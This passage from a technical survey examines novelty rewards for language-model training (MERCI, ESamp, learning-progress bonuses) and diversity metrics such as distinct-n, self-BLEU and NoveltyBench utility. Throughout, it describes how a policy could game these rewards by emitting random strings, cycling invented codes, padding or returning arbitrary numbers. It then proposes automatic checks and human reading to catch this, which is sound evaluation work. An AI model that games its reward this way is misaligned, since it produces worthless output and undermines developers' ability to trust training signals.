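This definition should exclude noise, because after a few random strings have failed to solve a problem, there is little doubt that the next one will fail too. But MERCI uses unfamiliarity as a substitute for uncertainty about the reward, on the grounds that uncertainty about an average shrinks in proportion to 1/n after n visits. A random string is always unfamiliar, even when there is little doubt that it will fail.

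Exact repeats of a long text are rare, so MERCI uses a network to estimate the visit count n. Each time a partial response occurs, the program flips a set of coins, each worth +1 or −1, and the network learns to predict the results from a language model's internal representation of the text. Its best prediction for each coin is the average of that coin's flips so far, and the square of that average is 1/n in expectation. The estimate of 1/n is about 0.25 after four visits and about 0.01 after 100. Similar texts have similar representations, so a new text can also get a low estimate if it resembles earlier ones. As with random network distillation, random strings lose their novelty only if their representations resemble one another.

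MERCI adds up these estimates over all tokens and takes the square root of the total. If 400 tokens are completely new, the bonus is 20. Another 400 new tokens raise it only to about 28, so padding adds less and less to the bonus. Taking the square root for each token before adding would give bonuses of 400 and 800.

Three filters limit the bonus further. The first keeps only the highest-scoring tokens in a response, and the second keeps only runs of several such tokens. Together they remove isolated odd words, but a long random string would pass both. The third removes material that is irrelevant to the task, such as Python code in a mathematics problem that the model must solve without tools. Like the hand-written rules in earlier sections, it requires someone to specify what counts as irrelevant. The paper reports better results than strong baselines on mathematics and on writing database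 queries, but its use of filters suggests that the count alone did not exclude noise.

### Predicting a model's deep layers

*Large Language Models Explore by Latent Distilling* presents ESamp, which comes closer to removing the advantage of noise. ESamp changes only how a model generates text, without training the model. Its small network predicts the model's deep-layer representation from the first layer and keeps learning during generation, so patterns the model has already used become predictable and lose their advantage. When the model writes several responses at once, they share this network, which steers each response away from patterns the others have used.

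If π_ref is the model's own probability for a token and q is the probability derived from the small network's prediction, the new probability is proportional to

π_ref × (π_ref / q)^β

If the model gives two tokens a probability of 0.3 each and the small network gives them 0.6 and 0.1, their weights become 0.25 and 0.39 with the default β of 0.25. A useless token might have a probability of one in a billion under the model and one in a trillion under the small network. That thousandfold gap multiplies its probability by only 5.6, so it remains extremely unlikely.

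An experiment in the paper shows how much this tie to the model's probabilities matters. The researchers also tried weights proportional to π_ref / q^β, which differ from the formula above only in lacking a factor of π_ref^β. Suppose the small network predicts perfectly, so that q equals π_ref and nothing is novel. ESamp then leaves every probability unchanged, but the variant with β = 0.5 takes the square root of each. A token with a probability of 0.3 gets a weight of 0.55, while 50,000 useless tokens, each with a probability of one in a billion, get a combined weight of about 1.6. On a set of competition problems, a seven-billion-parameter model solved 0.2% at the first attempt with this variant, compared with 4.8% with ESamp at the same β and 6.6% with ordinary sampling.

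The direction of the prediction error also seems to carry useful information. On the 2024 AIME competition problems, Qwen3-8B solved 70% at least once in 64 attempts with ordinary sampling and 80% with ESamp. Replacing the error with random noise of the same size lowered the ESamp result to 70%. The set has 30 problems, so the gain is three problems.

For story continuations, ESamp slightly reduced the average similarity between responses, from 0.58 to 0.57, and lowered perplexity from 4.08 to 3.55. The text therefore became a little more varied without becoming less predictable to a language model. ESamp keeps out noise by tying its choices to the model's own probabilities, but this also means that an original idea with an extremely low probability remains almost as unlikely under ESamp.

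### Learning progress over a model's own text

None of these methods rewards a language model for text that improves a predictor. Yang and colleagues' 2026 survey lists six intrinsic motivation methods for language models, including *CDE* and Sun and colleagues' token-level method, and none of them uses learning progress. The others rely on prediction error, counts or the model's uncertainty. One of them, INTUITOR, even rewards the model for being certain.

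The computation required is one likely obstacle. To measure how much a predictor learns from each of eight responses, a developer would have to train eight copies of it, one on each response, and test every copy on the same separate texts. With 100 test texts, this takes 800 evaluations per prompt, plus 100 before training, whereas a perplexity bonus needs eight. If the developer tested on all earlier responses instead, the number of evaluations would grow with the square of the number of responses, reaching about 50 million after 10,000 responses.

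Testing each copy only on the response it trained on would take less compute, but it would bring back the coin-toss problem in a stronger form, because a network can memorise a random string. In the houseplant example, memorising the useful answer could remove at most 46 nats of surprisal, while memorising the random string could remove at least 216.

A critic that predicts the final error would avoid most of the testing. However, the agent in the grid visited each of the 900 cells about 39 times on average, whereas a language model rarely writes the same response twice, so the critic would have to generalise from one text to another. It could probably learn that random tokens stay unpredictable, but learning which unfamiliar arguments a predictor will eventually learn to predict would be much harder.

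A policy could exploit even a perfect measure of progress. A predictor trained on English might at first assign a random string a surprisal of 300 nats. As it learns that all tokens are equally likely, the surprisal falls to 216 nats, and random text earns a reward during the fall. The policy could then switch to random Greek letters, and later to random digits, and earn a similar reward each time.

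Rewarding learning progress can also encourage worthless text. A policy could write about houseplants in an invented code until the predictor had learned it, then switch to a new code. A maze has a fixed number of rooms to learn, but a language model can keep producing new patterns for as long as they earn a reward. A correct and helpful answer that the predictor already predicts well would earn nothing, so training would still need a separate reward for quality.

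## Measuring whether new text is novel or only noisy

Training with a novelty reward should raise a policy's diversity scores. Researchers then have to determine whether the policy is producing more ideas or only more noise, which they cannot do with the scores that papers report most often.

### Distinct-n and self-BLEU

Distinct-n is the number of different n-grams in a set of responses divided by the total number of n-grams. Self-BLEU is the average overlap between each response's n-grams and those of the other responses to the same prompt, from 0 when the responses share none to 1 when they are identical. Random text shares almost no n-grams with other text, so it raises distinct-n and lowers self-BLEU, as a set of good and different answers would.

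Longer texts repeat more n-grams, so some researchers adjust distinct-n for length. *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025) gives the adjusted score as

(number of different n-grams) / (V × [1 − (1 − 1/V)^G])

where G is the total number of n-grams and V is the number of possible ones. The divisor is the number of different n-grams to expect if a program drew all G at random with equal probability. Random text therefore scores about 1 by construction, so the adjustment makes it the standard for perfect diversity.

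These scores can also stay nearly the same while the text changes a great deal. *Richness Is Not Evenness* (2026) compared the output of models before and after nine rounds of training on their own text. With ordinary sampling, distinct-2, distinct-3 and self-BLEU all changed by less than 0.024, rising in some runs and falling in others. Cross-perplexity, which scores text with a model that did not write it, became 3.8 times worse.

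*Intent Factored Generation* (2025) plots self-BLEU against perplexity, on the grounds that incoherent responses tend to have higher perplexity. This is better than using self-BLEU alone, since a rise in both variety and perplexity is a sign that the added variety may be noise. But good, unusual writing also raises perplexity, so researchers can use the two scores only to choose which text to examine.

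### Scores that resemble the training reward

A score similar to the training reward is the least informative. Training makes high-scoring text more probable, so the score should rise whether the text is good or exploits a flaw in the score.

Measuring only distinct 4-grams can make a model seem more varied even when its answers differ less in meaning. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a 4-gram reward raised the share of distinct 4-grams from 93.9% to 95.6%, but the number of answers with different meanings fell by about a third.

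The same caution applies to DARLING. Its classifier for general requests was trained on the same human labels as the classifier NoveltyBench uses to count distinct answers. DARLING's high count on that test is therefore weaker evidence than its gains in mathematics, where a program checked the answers.

### Counting only valid responses

A more direct solution is to leave failed responses out of the count. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, define what they call effective semantic diversity as

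(number of different meanings among the valid responses) / K

where K is the number of all responses, valid or not. They also give a version that averages a distance over all pairs of responses. For natural language, the distance between responses a and b is

V(a) × V(b) × (1 − similarity of a and b)

where V is a quality score from 0 to 1. For programs, the distance is 0 if both programs fail, or if both work and give the same outputs, and 1 otherwise.

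Suppose a policy answers the houseplant question eight times before training and eight times after. The first eight answers are all valid and give four different pieces of advice, each twice. Of the later eight, three are valid, and two of those give the same advice. The other five are different random strings.

| Measure | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Different responses, valid or not, divided by 8 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
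| Different valid responses, divided by 8 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Average distance between pairs, rule for programs | 0.86 | 0.61 |
| Average distance between pairs, rule for natural language | 0.86 | 0.07 |

(For the last row, V is 1 or 0, and two responses have a similarity of 1 if they give the same advice and 0 otherwise.)

Raw diversity rises while all three valid measures fall. The measure for programs falls least because it sets the distance between a working program and a broken one to the maximum. Eight copies of one working program score 0 on this measure, but replacing one copy with a broken program raises the score to 0.25. The other two measures don't have this flaw.

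Shypula and colleagues tested models on 108 open-ended programming tasks, with 32 programs per task. A program was valid if it ran without errors and returned a value for every test input, and two programs had the same meaning if all their outputs matched. Models trained with reinforcement learning were about 2.1 standard deviations less diverse than base models under an embedding measure, but about 1.5 standard deviations more diverse under effective semantic diversity. Base models looked more varied under the embedding measure largely because so many of their programs failed.

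This measure can rise because a model produces more valid programs, even if those programs are no more varied. Models trained on preferences scored higher than models with supervised fine-tuning alone for this reason, but they repeated themselves more when the researchers compared only valid programs. Researchers should therefore report the share of valid responses separately from the variety among them.

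The result also depends on the validity test. A program that ignores its input and returns an arbitrary number would pass this test, and a different number would count as a new meaning. A policy trained on the measure could earn a perfect score by choosing numbers at random, which is the noisy-TV problem again.

### Distinct and useful answers

Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025), in *NoveltyBench*, count an answer as different if a user who has seen the earlier ones would probably benefit from seeing it too. Their classifier for this agreed with human labels on 79% of test pairs. A second score, utility, adds quality. It assumes that after each answer the user asks for another with probability p, which the benchmark sets to 0.8. For k answers,

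utility = (1 − p)/(1 − pᵏ) × Σ pⁱ⁻¹ × newᵢ × uᵢ

Here newᵢ is 1 if answer i differs from all earlier answers and 0 otherwise, and uᵢ is a reward model's rating of its quality from 1 to 10. The fraction in front makes the weights sum to one.

Ranking the 20 models by distinct answers alone would put Llama-3.2-1B first, with 6.74 out of ten, but its utility was only 2.81. Gemma-2-2B had the highest utility, 4.63, with 5.66 distinct answers.

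Because the lowest quality score is 1, even gibberish adds to utility if the classifier labels it as new. Suppose a model gives the same answer ten times, with a quality of 8. Its utility is 1.79, since only the first answer counts. If nine different random strings replace the repeats, each with a quality of 1, utility rises to 2.57. Subtracting 1 from every quality score would remove this reward for noise, and both sets would then score 1.57.

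### Fifty outputs read by hand

For free text, a validity test can be as simple as a person reading a sample. Davydov and colleagues, who measure novelty as distance from the training corpus, acknowledge that nonsense is trivially novel under their definition. In mathematics and question answering, they therefore counted only correct answers. They could not do this for text that their models wrote without a prompt, so they took 50 such outputs from each of four small SmolLM2 models and removed the ones they considered incoherent (8, 6, 7 and 0 outputs). The novelty scores shifted slightly, but the trends stayed the same.

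This check supports the paper's comparisons, but a sample of 50 is too small to show much more. If 8 of 50 outputs are incoherent, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 29%. For the model with no incoherent outputs in its sample, the true share could still be as high as 7%. A fault that affects 1% of outputs has a 61% chance of not appearing in the sample.

The paper also reports median scores, which a minority of extreme outputs can hardly change. Even if the eight incoherent outputs were the most novel of the 50, removing them would only lower the median to roughly the 42nd percentile of the original ranking. A novelty reward is much more sensitive to such outputs because it applies to each response and is largest for the extreme ones.

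No one had trained these models to be novel, either. Davydov and colleagues suggest that future work could use their score as a training reward. That reward would create an incentive to write incoherent text, so the low shares in this sample are weak evidence of how a policy trained on it would behave.

### Automatic checks from a study of grammar rewards

Researchers can't read samples from every checkpoint, so they also need automatic checks. Fakharzadehjahromy, Wiman and colleagues (2026), in *SAGA*, developed a set of them while training models to write more grammatical Danish, Icelandic and Norwegian. Their reward combines lexical variety with the verdict of a parser, a program that analyses sentence structure. A model could learn to please the parser without writing better, so they flag a trained model if any of these conditions holds on 200 held-out prompts:

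- The share of sentences that the reward's parser accepts exceeds a quality score from an independent parser, Stanza, by more than 0.20.
- Lexical variety is more than 0.10 below that of the base model. The measure is the average share of different words in a moving window of 20 tokens.
- More than 15% of the 4-grams in a continuation are repeats.

The parser gap was the more sensitive check in one Danish run. When the researchers removed variety from the reward, lexical variety fell from 0.903 to 0.831, a permitted drop, but the gap exceeded 0.20. When they replaced graded parser scores with pass or fail verdicts, variety fell to 0.66 and the gap reached 0.29, so both checks would have flagged the model.

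The fixed threshold did not work for Icelandic. The Icelandic version of Stanza was trained on texts from the 10th to 18th centuries, and the gap was already 0.465 for the base model. The researchers instead flagged a model if its success rate was higher than the base model's when measured with the reward's parser but lower when measured with Stanza. sDPO, an online reinforcement learning method, raised the success rate from 70.4% to 82.7% with the reward's parser but lowered it from 75.8% to 71.8% with Stanza. GRPO brought both rates to 74.8%, which was also a rise with the reward's parser and a fall with Stanza.

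With 400 prompts, the standard error of such a difference is about 3 points if the samples are independent, so either fall could be due to chance. SAGA's own second round of Icelandic training, with 85.4% and 72.0%, also meets the condition, although the paper's results table does not mark it. A directional rule therefore needs a margin for sampling error, and researchers need to apply it to every model.

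### Adapting the checks to novelty rewards

For a novelty reward, the equivalent of the parser gap is the difference between the reward's novelty score and an independent measure of novelty. The two usually have different scales, so a researcher could express each as a change from the starting model, in standard deviations. A count of distinct valid answers would be a better independent measure than a second embedding model, which may also place nonsense far from ordinary text.

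The directional rule is simpler and flags a policy if its novelty score rises while its number of distinct valid answers falls. The choice of baseline matters. In the 4-gram experiment, ordinary GRPO reduced the number of distinct answers even further, so the novelty reward did preserve some real variety. Comparing the policy with both the starting model and a run without the novelty reward would show this.

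For a novelty reward, the check on lexical variety has to flag a rise instead of a fall, because random words raise variety, whereas the repetition that a grammar reward can cause lowers it. Reversing SAGA's threshold to flag a rise of more than 0.10 would not work, because variety cannot exceed 1 and the Danish base model was already at 0.903. A researcher could instead set an upper limit based on human answers to similar prompts. The repetition check is still useful unchanged, since a reward for surprisal under a frozen model can lead a policy to repeat one string of unlikely tokens.

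### Signals to watch during training

Since each measure misses some failures, a developer needs several. The table matches them to the failures from earlier sections.

| Signal | Failure it can reveal | Failure it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Perplexity under a frozen model | Random text and rare tokens | Fluent text on the wrong subject |
| Length of text after the answer | Added problems and remarks | Padding before the answer |
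| Share of lines in other languages | Language switching | Nonsense in the right language |
| Number of distinct valid answers | Variety that consists of failed responses | Faults that the validity test overlooks |
| Human reading of the most novel responses | Exploits that nobody expected | Faults in responses with ordinary novelty scores |

The developer must compute perplexity with a frozen model, because a policy that learns to write an odd string also learns to predict it. The developer should record the highest token surprisals as well as the average.

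On math problems, the developer should count the text that comes after the first marked answer. For open-ended requests, the developer can compare the total length of responses with the length of the starting model's responses to the same prompts. The developer also needs a run without the novelty reward to interpret the share of text in other languages.

Reading the most novel responses is a far more efficient way to find noise than reading a random sample of all responses. Suppose 100 of 10,000 responses are noise, and all 100 are among the 500 with the highest novelty rewards. A random sample of 50 from all the responses would contain no noise about 60% of the time. A random sample of 50 from the top 500 would contain none less than once in 50,000 attempts. The developer still needs a random sample of all the responses to estimate how common noise is.

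*Death of the Novel(ty)* offers a good set of questions for readers. In the study, 26 professional writers judged whether an expression made sense by itself, whether it fitted the passage, and whether it was original. In text from the OLMo-2 model, the odds that an expression that made sense by itself also fitted its passage fell by about 38% for each standard-deviation increase in n-gram novelty. Human writing showed no such decline. However, close reading is slow. Ten passages of about 400 words took each writer two to three hours and cost about $100.

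Language models can screen more text, but they also need checking. *Death of the Novel(ty)* found that leading models had particular trouble recognising expressions that did not fit their context. In their study of commonsense sentences, Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4o which of two sets was more diverse. It chose the second set 87% of the time, even though they had randomised the order, so they had it score each set from 1 to 5 instead and averaged five attempts. A developer can test such a judge before training by mixing shuffled sentences, off-topic answers and padded solutions into a set of good responses and counting how many of the bad ones it flags.
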